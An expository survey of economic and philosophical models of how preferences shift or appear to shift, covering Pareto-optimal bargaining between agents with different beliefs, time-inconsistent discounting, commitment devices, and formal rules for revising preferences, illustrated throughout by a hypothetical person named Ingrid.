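$$w_j' = \frac{w_j\,P_j(o \mid h)}{\sum_k w_k\,P_k(o \mid h)},$$

where $o$ is the new observation and $h$ is everything the machine had seen and done before it. The machine then takes the action with the highest weighted sum of expected utilities, using each member's own beliefs to work out that member's expected utility. Every Pareto-optimal plan follows this rule from some set of starting weights, provided that the machine remembers everything and can choose between plans by chance at the start.

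If all the members give the same probability to every observation, the rule multiplies all the weights by the same number, so their relative sizes don't change. Harsanyi's fixed weights are therefore a special case. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, and even a machine that ignores Bob can be Pareto-optimal, so the members still have to bargain over them.

The formula is the same as Bayes' rule for updating the probabilities of hypotheses, and the proof uses this. Imagine that someone tosses a coin out of the robot's sight before anything else happens. The coin decides whether the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, or works as Bob believes and only his counts. A robot that maximises expected utility in this imaginary world learns about the coin from what it observes, and the probability it gives to Alice's side is her weight.

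But no such coin exists, and Critch calls it a fiction that links "is" and "ought". In ordinary Bayesian updating, the weight on a hypothesis measures how likely it is to be true. Here it measures how much someone's wishes count, and Alice's wish for cake doesn't become more correct because she guessed the colour. The robot also judges Alice's prospects by Alice's beliefs and Bob's by Bob's, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would blend the two forecasts into one and use it for everyone.

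### Fixed utilities, drifting priorities

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tests the rule on a simulated grid of ice. One owner wants the machine to reach goal 1 and believes its moves always work. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes each move fails with probability 0.2.

In the first run, the moves always worked. The machine set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned and headed for goal 1. Each success multiplies the first owner's weight relative to the second's by 1/0.8, so eight successes multiply it by about six. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. The first owner had given failure a probability of zero, so that owner's weight fell to zero and no later evidence could raise it.

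Neither the owners' utility functions nor the policy changed, but someone who saw only the first path would probably think the machine's preferred destination had changed.

The same could happen to Ingrid. Suppose she can move freely between the bank and the museum each month, and starts with a weight of 0.6 on pay and 0.4 on interest. Her interest subagent thinks there is a 75% chance that the museum's visitor numbers will rise in any month, and her pay subagent thinks the chance is 50%. Visitor numbers don't affect the pay or the interest of either job.

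| What Ingrid has learned | Weight on pay | Weight on interest | Bank | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Visitor numbers rose once | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| They rose twice | 0.4 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.8 |

After two good months, Ingrid leaves the bank for the museum. Both subagents here value the jobs exactly as before, but her friends would say she has come to care more about interesting work, and a changing-preference model would describe her the same way.

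This example also suggests a way to look for the effect, because ordinary utility maximisers with fixed tastes ignore news that has no bearing on their options, whereas Ingrid responds to it. But nobody can ask her subagents for their forecasts in advance, and a modeller who makes up the forecasts afterwards can explain almost any drift.

### What prediction leaves out

The rule explains a change in preferences only if one subagent predicted events better than the other. A year at the museum might make Ingrid fonder of the work, but the weights won't shift if both subagents predicted the year's events equally well. A bad night's sleep might make her want a quieter job, but it doesn't affect the weights if both subagents thought it equally likely.

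The rule also doesn't explain why she picks different health plans at work and at her sister's. A shift in the weights lasts until new evidence reverses it, so arriving at her sister's would have to be evidence for one subagent's forecasts, and returning to the office would have to be equally strong evidence for the other's.

### When a member loses the bet

The case for shifting the weights also depends on when the members agree to it. Alice and Bob both want the bet before they see the cake. Once they see that it is red, Bob would get nothing from the deal and would rather split the cake. By then, splitting it and giving it all to Alice are both Pareto-optimal, so Pareto optimality no longer gives Bob a reason to keep his word. Critch and Russell therefore say that such contracts could help negotiations only if the members remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled.

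At each step of the first run, Desai and colleagues simulated how well the second owner would expect to do from then on. This expectation stayed high until the machine turned towards goal 1, then fell sharply. They warn that an owner in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. In the paper's NIPS reviews (2018), one referee doubted that people would accept such a policy in the first place, since they often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favours someone else.

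Ingrid's subagents can't separate as two countries can, but it's unclear when they would have made an agreement. If she has already seen the visitor numbers when she first asks herself how much pay should count, the theorem gives her no reason to count it less. A brain might still give more influence to whichever subagent has predicted well, perhaps because it reinforces habits based on good predictions. That claim about how brains learn would need its own evidence.

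It is also unclear why the subagents of one person would keep disagreeing. Robert Aumann proved that people who start with the same prior beliefs can't disagree if they have common knowledge of each other's current beliefs. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch replied that people start with different priors because their genes and cultures differ, and that they rarely have common knowledge of what they disagree about. The point about genes and cultures is weaker for subagents, which share a body and an upbringing.

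Subagents might disagree because they draw on different memories. Each would then have information the other could use, but Critch told Filan that sharing information is "completely missing from the paper". The 2017 paper suggests that a member might give up some weight in exchange for what another member knows. If Ingrid's subagents shared everything and came to agree, their weights would stop shifting.

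### Should one mind bet against itself?

Before the robot looks at the cake, Alice expects her weight to rise from 0.5 to 0.82 on average, because she thinks it will probably go to 0.9. Bob expects the same for his own weight. They can't both be right, so their agreement to the bet may be only weak evidence that the bet is a good one.

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) distinguish such bets from trades based on different tastes. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, they can swap fruit without either being mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues count a deal with an uncertain outcome as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and would still prefer it under some single shared belief. The cake bet fails this test because Alice gains only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3.

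Their condition still allows people with different beliefs to share risk. In one of their examples, an inventor thinks her company has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own $1 million. An investor puts the chance at 30% and is willing to pay the $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. Both would also want this deal if they agreed that the chance was 90%, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

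In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment might all vote for a two-thirds rule because each side expects to have more than two thirds of the votes.

We could instead require the committee to have a single set of probabilities and a single utility function, and to follow its members whenever they all agree. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser, and later Philippe Mongin, showed that this requirement leads to a dictatorship when the members' beliefs differ. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the result to a wider class of preferences, and shows that even a slight difference in beliefs can leave the committee following only one member's preferences. Critch and Russell's robot avoids dictatorship because the weight it gives Alice depends on the colour of the cake. Shifting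 weights are therefore hard to avoid if the committee wants to respect every unanimous preference, but a committee that accepts Gilboa and colleagues' test can turn down the bet and keep its weights fixed.

In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) objects that the bargain gives a poor result when the acting agent knows more than the members do. Suppose the robot has good evidence that red and green are equally likely. By its estimate, the bet is worth only 15 each to Alice and Bob, while splitting the cake gives them 20 each. If their utilities are on a common scale, the bet also produces a total of 30 whatever the colour, compared with 40 for splitting. Pitis concludes that we should try to unify the members' probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem would then apply again, and a robot with equal weights would split the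 cake.

How far the objection applies to Ingrid depends on whether she knows anything her subagents don't. On a strict reading of the fixed-committee model she can't, because there is nobody besides the subagents. But people can often step back from a hope or a fear and make a more balanced forecast. If Ingrid can see herself that visitor numbers are as likely to fall as to rise, she has little reason to change how much her salary matters because of two lucky months.

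## Why do people abandon their own plans?

Ingrid planned in January to save, but she spent the money in March, although she had learned nothing new in between. Critch and Russell's theorem can't explain her change of mind, because in it the subagents' weights change only when one predicts events better than another. But subagents can also differ in patience, which is enough to make a committee put off saving even when its utilities are fixed.

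### A committee that procrastinates

We can apply an example from Pitis to Ingrid, who either plays or works each day. Her play subagent gets 0.5 from a day of play, and her work subagent gets 0.3 from a day of work. For every day of waiting, each subagent multiplies a payoff by its discount factor. The play subagent's discount factor is 0.5, because it cares mostly about today. The work subagent's is 0.9, because the rewards of work come late anyway and another day makes little difference. The committee gives the subagents equal weight and adds up their values.

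| Plan | Play subagent | Work subagent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Seen from today, a day of play tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a day of work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so work narrowly wins. But when tomorrow comes, the committee compares 0.5 for play with 0.3 for work, just as it did the day before. It puts work off again each day, and Ingrid ends up with the worst plan in the table.

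The two subagents have fixed utilities, one for play and one for work. On any given morning, the committee is an ordinary utility maximiser, as Harsanyi's theorem implies. But each subagent discounts from the present day, so the committee ranks Wednesday's options differently on Tuesday than it did on Monday.

### Why fixed weights fail

Pitis proves that this problem is general. The theorem keeps Harsanyi's premises (expected utility and Pareto indifference), which force the committee to use a weighted sum with the same weights in every situation. It then adds two more:

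- **Dynamic consistency.** What the committee prefers today for tomorrow is what it will prefer tomorrow, and the same goes for each subagent. Together with expected utility, this makes the value of a plan equal to today's payoff plus a discount factor times the value of the rest.
- **Technical conditions.** The rule must work for any preferences the subagents might have, including different discount factors, and every subagent must make some difference to the result.

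No rule satisfies all of these premises if there are at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two.

To see why, take two plans that begin with the same day and then diverge in a way that only the play subagent cares about. Suppose the difference will be worth $D$ to that subagent tomorrow. Today it is worth $\gamma_{\text{play}}D$ to the subagent, and therefore $w_{\text{play}}\gamma_{\text{play}}D$ to the committee. Tomorrow it will be worth $w_{\text{play}}D$ to the committee, which must discount this by its own factor. So

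$$w_{\text{play}}\,\gamma_{\text{play}}\,D = \gamma_{\text{committee}}\,w_{\text{play}}\,D,$$

and the committee's discount factor has to be 0.5. The same argument for the work subagent makes it 0.9.

The proof also assumes that the committee ignores its past. If we drop that assumption, the weights can depend on history, and Pitis shows that consistency then requires each subagent's weight to shrink by its own discount factor every day:

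$$w_i' \propto w_i\,\gamma_i.$$

On the second day the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Play scores 0.25 and work 0.27, as the committee expected, so Ingrid works. The formula resembles Critch and Russell's, but it uses discount factors instead of probabilities, and its weights change without any new information.

The weights also keep shifting. After ten days, the play subagent has less than 0.3% of the work subagent's weight, and Ingrid never plays again. This suits the committee's priorities on the first day, but it is unclear why those should govern the rest of her life. Pitis therefore suggests letting the influence of earlier days fade by mixing some of the original weights back in at every step. If we rescale the weights to keep work's at 1, play's would fall to 0.56 on the second day, and mixing in 5% of the original weights raises it to 0.58. Play then scores 0.289 against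 0.3 for work, so Ingrid still keeps to her plan. If her tastes later change, her choices can gradually come to reflect the new ones.

### Can a group be consistent over time?

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, reach a similar result without lotteries. In their model, all members experience the same stream of consumption but discount it differently. If the group's utility function is smooth, respects unanimous preferences and is time-consistent, it must use one member's discount factor. When every member has a different discount factor, that member is a dictator.

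A group that averages its members' discount factors can reject a change that every member wants. Suppose one member cares only about today, with a discount factor of 0, and another cares equally about every day, with a factor of 1. The group can choose to have one more unit today, six fewer tomorrow and six more the day after. Each member values this change at one unit, but a group with the average factor of 0.5 values it at 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and turns it down.

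Adding up the members' utilities avoids this, but it makes the group present-biased, meaning less patient about immediate rewards than about distant ones. In Jackson and Yariv's example, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience one of 0.8. Together they choose whether each gets 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow. Taking the 10 gives a total of 20, and waiting gives 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both rewards are a day further off, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait. The group is more patient about distant rewards because the impatient member hardly values them, which leaves the decision to the patient one.

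With many members whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weight on a payoff $t$ days away is

$$\int_0^1 x^t\,dx = \frac{1}{1+t}.$$

This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists had already proposed as a description of impatience in animals and people.

Jackson and Yariv also tested whether people choose this way on behalf of others. Sixty subjects at a laboratory in Los Angeles each made 38 choices that determined payments to a group of three. The experimenters assigned each member a discount factor and calculated how much each stream of payments would be worth to that member. In one pair of choices, the first two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9.

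| Option | First member | Second member | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 one period later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 after one period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 after two periods | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

More than a third of subjects took the earlier payment in the first choice and the later one in the second, as someone maximising the total would. Across all the choices that tested for consistency, 75% of subjects were present-biased and only one subject was consistent. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, while the rest also disliked inequality.

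The experiment shows how people combine other people's interests, but nobody in it had to wait for anything or had a chance to abandon a plan. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, make a related objection. They distinguish three properties:

- Stationarity means that delaying two options equally doesn't change which one you prefer today.
- Time invariance means that you rank future options the same way whatever today's date is.
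- Time consistency means that you still want to follow your plan when the time comes.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's subjects violated stationarity, but they could have been time-consistent if their preferences also changed with the date. To test this, an experimenter would have to let a subject choose a plan, deliver its first payment, and then ask the subject to choose again.

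The theorem has the same loophole. A committee can respect all its members and keep to its plans if it gives up time invariance, and the weights it needs are the ones Pitis found. Millner and Heal also note that these weights are equivalent to constant weights on each member's lifetime utility, counted from a fixed starting date. So Ingrid's committee doesn't have to change if its members keep discounting from the day they made the plan.

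Whether that is reasonable depends on whether the starting date matters. In Millner and Heal's example, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit equal shares of a fortune at sixty. Ada spends hers, and Bertha saves. If a planner returned after ten years and gave them equal weight again, Ada would get some of Bertha's savings. Most people would find that unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. Ingrid's play subagent has also had a day of play, but it will get another if the committee sets its weights each morning without taking that day into account.

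### One self at a time

A model with changing preferences can explain procrastination without subagents. The economist Robert Strotz analysed how plans break down in the 1950s. Suppose a person multiplies a payoff $k$ days away by $D(k)$ and uses the same function every day. Her trade-off between two future dates depends on how far away they are, so it can change as they get closer. She will stick to her plans in all circumstances only if each extra day of waiting reduces a payoff by the same proportion, so that $D(k) = \delta^k$. With any other function, she will later want to change some of her plans even if her tastes stay the same.

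The best-known exception is the quasi-hyperbolic formula, which David Laibson applied to personal saving in 1997:

$$U_t = u(c_t) + \beta \sum_{k \ge 1} \delta^k u(c_{t+k}).$$

Here $u(c_t)$ is the utility of what she consumes at time $t$, and $\delta$ is an ordinary discount factor. The parameter $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of all future utility relative to the present. If $\beta = 1$, her preferences are consistent over time.

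We can see the effect in two questions that Ashraf, Karlan and Yin asked bank clients in the Philippines for *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). Would they rather have 200 pesos today or 300 in a month? Would they rather have 200 pesos in six months or 300 in seven? Suppose a client has a $\beta$ of 0.6 and a monthly $\delta$ of 0.99, and values money in proportion to its amount.

| Choice | Value of 200 pesos | Value of 300 pesos |
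|---|---|---|
| Today or in one month | 200 | 178 |
| In six months or in seven | 113 | 168 |

She takes the 200 pesos today but plans to wait for the 300 in the later choice. When the six months are up, she will face the first choice again and take the 200.

About 27% of the clients were more impatient about the near choice than the distant one. But about 20% showed the opposite pattern, which a $\beta$ below 1 can't explain. Ashraf and colleagues attribute it mostly to noise. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016) also conclude in *Measuring Time Preferences* that answers about money partly reflect things other than patience. Someone short of cash this month, for example, might take the 200 pesos however patient she is.

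A two-member committee can reproduce the quasi-hyperbolic formula exactly. For example, one subagent could care only about today and have a weight of 0.4, while the other has a discount factor of $\delta$ and a weight of 0.6. If they have the same $u$, today's consumption gets a total weight of 1 and consumption $k$ periods later gets $0.6\,\delta^k$, so $\beta$ is the patient subagent's weight.

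Committees with other discount factors can behave differently, however. *Parent Bias* (Lichand and Thibaud, 2020) reports an experiment in Malawi in which parents divided future consumption between themselves and their children. Almost a third of participants planned to give their children a larger share when the date was further away. Many then took back some of the children's share as the date approached, even while it was still in the future. Present bias can't explain this, because it discounts the parent's future consumption and the child's by the same proportion. A committee could produce this behaviour if one subagent cared about the parent's consumption with a discount factor of 0.5 and another cared about the child's with a factor of 0.9. The parent's share would then gain weight relative to the child's as the date approached. One agent with two discount rates would behave the same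 way, so the finding is evidence against simple present bias but doesn't show that the parent is made up of subagents.

### Successive selves as players

If Ingrid knows that her preferences will change, she has to plan around her later choices. Laibson models her as a series of selves playing a game. Each self controls only what she does in its own period, but cares about what the later selves will do.

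In the teaching notes *Commitment*, Ingrid can see only one of three films: an acceptable one today worth 6, a good one next week worth 10, or a great one in two weeks worth 16. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$, the great film is worth 8 to her today, so she would like to wait for it. But next week the good film will be worth 10 to her and the great one still only 8, so she would see the good one. The good film is worth only 5 to her today, less than the 6 she gets from the acceptable one. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and sees the acceptable film today. If she is naive, she plans to see the great film but gives in next week and sees the good one. She therefore sees a worse film if she is sophisticated than if she is naive, unless she can commit to the great one by buying a non-refundable ticket.

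The psychiatrist George Ainslie described how a person's present and future selves might cooperate without an outside commitment. Suppose saving costs Ingrid 10 this month and brings her 15 later, with $\beta = 0.6$ and $\delta = 1$. Saving this month is then worth −10 + 9 = −1 to her, so she won't do it if she considers this month alone. But saving next month is worth 0.6 × (15 − 10) = 3 to her now. If she believes that a lapse this month will lead to another next month, she is choosing between saving twice, which is worth 2, and not saving at all, so she saves. A personal rule can work this way because each choice becomes a precedent for later ones.

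Ingrid's rule can easily fail. If she persuades herself that a weekend away is a special case, it no longer sets a precedent. If she knows which month will be the last, she won't save in that month, so she has no reason to save in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. And if she expects never to save whatever she does today, she has no reason to start. The same $\beta$ and $\delta$ therefore fit both a lifelong saver and someone who never saves. To predict which she will be, we also need to know what she expects of herself.

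### Planners and doers

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin combined the two approaches in their 1981 planner–doer model. The planner is like a member of a fixed committee and cares about the person's whole life. The doers are like successive selves, with a new one each day who cares only about that day. The doer controls what the person does, but the planner can influence the doer by making indulgence less enjoyable, for instance through guilt, or by adopting rules that limit the doer's choices.

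Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's dual-self model, published in 2006, has a similar structure. A long-run self and a series of short-run selves get the same enjoyment from the present, but only the long-run self cares about the future. The long-run self can make a short-run self behave differently, but this takes effort, which in the simplest version is proportional to the immediate pleasure the person gives up.

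Suppose spending her money in March is worth 10 to Ingrid and saving it is worth 15, but self-control reduces her payoff by 0.6 for each unit of pleasure she forgoes. Saving is then worth 15 − 6 = 9, so she spends. In January the money hasn't arrived, and she can choose a payroll deduction without facing temptation. She would choose it even if it reduced her payoff by 4. Her long-run self always judges saving by the same standard, but saving is harder to carry out in March, which makes her behaviour look like a change of preference.

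The division of labour between selves in these models has encouraged researchers to look for matching systems in the brain. But the model doesn't require two selves, because the long-run self's problem can also be written as one person maximising a utility function that includes a penalty for resisting temptation.

### Who would pay to be tied down?

These models make different predictions about whether someone will pay for a restriction on her own future choices.

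| Model | Would she pay to bind herself? |
|---|---|
| Committee with equal weights every day | Yes, if it foresees its procrastination |
| Committee with weights that depend on history | No, because it keeps to its plan anyway |
| Quasi-hyperbolic and naive | No, because she expects to keep to her plan |
| Quasi-hyperbolic and sophisticated | Yes, if the restriction changes what she will do |
| Dual-self | Yes, even if she would have resisted temptation |

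In Pitis's example, the committee assigns a value of 3.20 to playing once and then working, and 1.00 to endless play, so it should be willing to give up as much as 2.20 to bind itself. But the binding plan cuts the play subagent's value from 1.00 to 0.50, so under the unanimity rule that subagent would veto it. Whether the committee would bind itself therefore depends on its decision rule as well as its members' patience.

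In the dual-self model, Ingrid may value the payroll deduction even when she would save without it. If self-control reduced her utility by only 0.3 for each unit of pleasure she gave up, saving would be worth 12 and she would do it unaided. She would still give up as much as 3 for the deduction, because it would spare her the effort. A quasi-hyperbolic Ingrid who expected to save anyway would give up nothing for it.

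Ashraf and colleagues worked with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao to test the demand for commitment. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and randomly assigned them to three groups. Marketers visited one group and offered an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or savings total the client chose. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account. A second group got the same visit and encouragement to save but wasn't offered the new account, and a third group got no visit.

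Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28%) opened an account. Women who had been more impatient about the near choice in the survey were about 16 percentage points more likely to accept than other women, though the estimate is imprecise. For men, the difference was small and not statistically significant. After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the group without a visit, about 80% of what clients had saved beforehand. Clients assigned to the offer were also 6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings by over 20% than clients who got only the encouragement.

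Savings varied widely around the average. Half the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos after a year. But clients left the money in 109 of the 110 accounts that had reached their chosen date. Some clients may have wanted to protect their savings from other people rather than from themselves. In *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, Ashraf and colleagues report that the offer led married women with little bargaining power at home to spend more on durable goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances.

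Later evidence makes it harder to treat demand for commitment as a sign of self-knowledge. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they made a set number of visits over the next four weeks. The conditional option never pays more, so the only reason to choose it is to change one's own behaviour. Yet 64% chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16.

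The researchers then offered $80 for going to the gym *less* often than each target, and between 27% and 34% accepted. About half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Few people can need help with both, so many of these choices probably reflect confusion about the offer. When the researchers told some members that people at their gym tended to overestimate how often they would go, fewer of them chose the contracts for more visits. This makes sense if people who know their weaknesses also know they may miss the target and lose the $80.

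The members had a self-control problem, and most seem to have been partly aware of it. From their forecasts, their actual visits and what they would pay for a reward per visit, Carrera and colleagues estimated an average $\beta$ of 0.55, though the members behaved as if they believed it was 0.84. Someone who expects to make eight visits should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. On average, the members valued such rewards at more than they could expect to earn from them, which suggests that they wanted an incentive to go more often. But the size of this excess was unrelated to who took the contracts, and the researchers estimate that those who took them were worse off on average, by between $8 and $19.

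Partial awareness can be especially harmful, because it may lead someone to choose a restriction that is too weak to work. *When Commitment Fails* describes a savings experiment in which low-income clients chose their own savings plans and penalties for missing a payment. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money.

*Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (Laibson, 2015) considers why people buy so few commitments outside experiments. In its model, even someone with a serious self-control problem may prefer to stay flexible if her time will be much more valuable on some days than on others, if delay does little harm, if she underestimates the problem, or if the commitment is expensive. So if Ingrid refused to pay $10 for a payroll deduction, we would learn little about which model fits her.

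People can abandon a plan because they are winning or losing, as well as out of impatience. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues compared what traders and experimental subjects planned with what they later did. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses, but they tended to cash in gains early and chase losses. More of them were willing to take the risk in the first place when they could commit to their original strategy. A model in which people only discount the future too steeply would miss this effect of gains and losses.

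## In what ways can preferences themselves change?

Ingrid may have the same tastes in March, when she spends her pension money, as she had in January. In most models that explain her lapse, only the pull of immediate rewards changes. But people also come to want different things, and the term "preference change" covers at least five kinds of event.

| What changes | Example | What a fixed utility function needs to absorb it |
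|---|---|---|
| Information | Ingrid hears that the bank will move her department to another city, and now prefers the museum | Nothing new, since only the probabilities change |
| Bodily state | At ten o'clock she wants a salad for lunch, and at two she wants a pie | Outcomes that include her state, such as "a pie when hungry" |
| Salient features | She picks the cheaper health plan at work and the one with wider cover at her sister's | Outcomes that include the setting, or how the plans look to her there |
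| Basic taste | After years at the bank, she cares more about order and less about novelty | Outcomes that include her tastes at the time |
| Self-knowledge | She takes a month off to paint and discovers that what she wanted all along was time alone | Uncertainty about her own utilities |

If outcomes can include anything, some fixed function fits every row, so it is more useful to ask whether the function also fits her plans. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), imagines liking lemon sorbet best on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream best on Fridays. If a friend asks on Monday what to deliver on Friday, the sensible answer is chocolate. Pettigrew values the pleasure of eating on both days, and only its source changes. Pettigrew's brother refused to learn to like broccoli, on the grounds that he would then eat it and he hates it. This is odd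 because he applies his current taste to meals he would eat after that taste had changed.

Hunger fits the same pattern as long as Ingrid plans sensibly. But suppose she orders next week's dinners on an empty stomach and chooses pies for days when she knows she will eat a large lunch. Her hunger today then changes how she ranks next week's meals, which a preference for "a pie when hungry" doesn't explain.

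Discovering what one wanted all along is easy to confuse with a change in basic taste, but only a change in taste can be fully predictable. Suppose Ingrid thinks painting is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2 to her, so her estimate is 5. A month of painting will move her estimate up or down, but she can't expect it to rise on average, because then she should have raised it already. By contrast, someone who joins the police may know that the job will make them value conformity more, without thinking that they secretly value it now.

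### Preferences that follow from what is salient

Ingrid's health plans are the kind of case that Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, set out to model. At any moment, only some properties of the options motivate a person, and these make up her motivational state $M$. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties and doesn't change. The model's central condition is

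$$x \succeq_M y \iff \{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\} \geq \{P \in M : y \text{ has } P\},$$

where $\geq$ is the weighing relation. She ignores every property outside $M$ and ranks the options by the properties that are left.

In one example, a person choosing cakes ranks "sweet and healthy" highest, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither. This single ranking produces different choices between a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy one that isn't sweet.

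| What motivates her | What she sees in the sweet cake | What she sees in the healthy cake | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet | Healthy | Healthy cake |
| Sweetness only | Sweet | Nothing | Sweet cake |
| Health only | Nothing | Healthy | Healthy cake |
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing | Indifferent |

Dietrich and List prove that complete and transitive preferences have this form exactly when they meet two conditions:

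- She is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties.
- If a new property starts to motivate her and neither of two options has it, her preference between them stays the same.

The proof assumes that if two motivational states are possible, so is the state containing only the properties they share. Without these shared states, the agent's preferences in one state could be unrelated to her preferences in another.

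Suppose Ingrid ranks wide cover above a low price. If only price motivates her at work, but both price and cover motivate her at her sister's, she chooses the cheaper plan at work and the wider one at her sister's. The model rules out different choices in two places if price and cover, and nothing else, motivate her in both.

To predict more than this, we need a separate hypothesis about which settings bring which properties to mind, or at least some limit on the states, and even a weak limit helps. For example, if no more than three properties can motivate her at once, there are at most eight combinations of those properties, so she can't sort her options into more than eight ranks.

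New information doesn't easily explain Ingrid's switch, because she would have to unlearn something on her way back to the office. Bayesian learning also can't explain how someone comes to consider a possibility she had never thought of. A person whose preferences changed only through learning would have no reason to restrict her own later choices. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting alcoholism who stays out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, he would find the tempting properties of wine salient and want to drink.

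They also offer a reading in which each setting changes how a person perceives her options, while her preferences over the options as she perceives them stay fixed. Someone who sees no difference between a caffè latte and a flat white will be indifferent between them, but may prefer one after learning to tell them apart. A fixed utility function can therefore account for changes in salience if its outcomes are perceptions. A drawback is that Ingrid and the person selling her the health plans no longer choose from the same list.

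Neither reading covers a change in the weighing relation itself, which is fixed in the model. For example, Ingrid might have both order and novelty in mind when she joins the bank and again ten years later, but rank them differently the second time.

### Keeping preferences consistent after a change

When one preference changes, others usually have to change too. Richard Bradley, whose Strong Maximality rule allows choice without complete preferences, has also worked out how a change in one desire should spread. Bradley starts from Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which a proposition's desirability $V$ is the average value of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. If Ingrid comes to want $A$ more or less than before, Bradley's rule keeps fixed how much anything else adds once $A$ is given:

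$$V_{new}(X \text{ and } A) - V_{new}(A) = V_{old}(X \text{ and } A) - V_{old}(A).$$

Suppose interesting work becomes 3 points more desirable to Ingrid, while dull work stays the same. Every interesting job then rises by 3, whatever else is good or bad about it. If the museum job has an 80% chance of being interesting, it rises by 2.4, and if the bank job has a 20% chance, it rises by 0.6. If the bank scored 7.0 and the museum 6.2 before the change, she now prefers the museum by 8.6 to 7.6. The rule wouldn't apply if she had come to like interesting work only when it involved paintings, because interesting work would then rise more at the museum than at the bank.

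Sven Ove Hansson's *Changes in preference* (1995) models preference change without numbers and distinguishes four operations. In a revision, someone acquires a preference, such as "the museum is better than the bank". In a contraction, she loses one, which can leave a preference gap. The other two add an option to the ranking or remove one from it. The central condition is that the new ranking must be consistent and include the required change, but otherwise differ as little as possible from the old one.

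Suppose Ingrid ranks the bank above a school and the school above the museum, and then comes to prefer the museum to the bank. She could move the museum to the top or the bank to the bottom. Either way, she reverses two of her three comparisons, so minimal change doesn't determine which move she should make. That depends on what prompted the revision. If she has just spent an enjoyable day at the museum, it makes sense to move it, but if she has just read about a scandal at the bank, she should move the bank. Hansson therefore lets the modeller mark some options as the ones to move first.

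Grüne-Yanoff and Hansson later developed the parallel between revising preferences and revising beliefs. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff compares this approach with Bradley's and calls Bradley's unrealistic. One objection is that it disregards what a person's preferences reveal about similarity and incompleteness. Bradley's rule needs a desirability for every option, so it can't start from the preferences of someone who hasn't ranked two jobs against each other.

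Both approaches mostly describe what happens after a preference changes. They explain how Ingrid should adjust her other preferences once she likes the museum more, but not why she came to like it more. *Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, adds one cause, the discovery of a possibility nobody had foreseen. Its rules also keep preferences consistent with as little change as possible, and use default assumptions where a person's preferences are only partly known.

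### Do tastes change at all?

Stigler and Becker argued in 1977 that economists shouldn't explain behaviour by changes in taste. They held that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and compared them to the Rocky Mountains. In their view, people differ in their circumstances and skills instead.

In their theory, people want basic things such as the enjoyment of music, and produce them from time, purchases and skill. Listening to music builds the skill, so each later hour produces more enjoyment. Suppose an hour at an exhibition gives Ingrid one unit of enjoyment when she starts at the museum and three units a year later, while an hour at the cinema always gives her two. She switches from films to exhibitions, although a unit of enjoyment is worth the same to her as before. Addiction can work similarly, with past consumption changing the effect of the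 next dose.

The theory is useful in practice because it leads economists to look for a change in prices, income or experience before they say that someone's tastes have changed. But they need a way to measure skill apart from the choices the theory is meant to explain. If our only evidence that Ingrid has become better at enjoying exhibitions is that she now goes to more of them, saying that her skill has grown explains no more than saying that her taste has changed.

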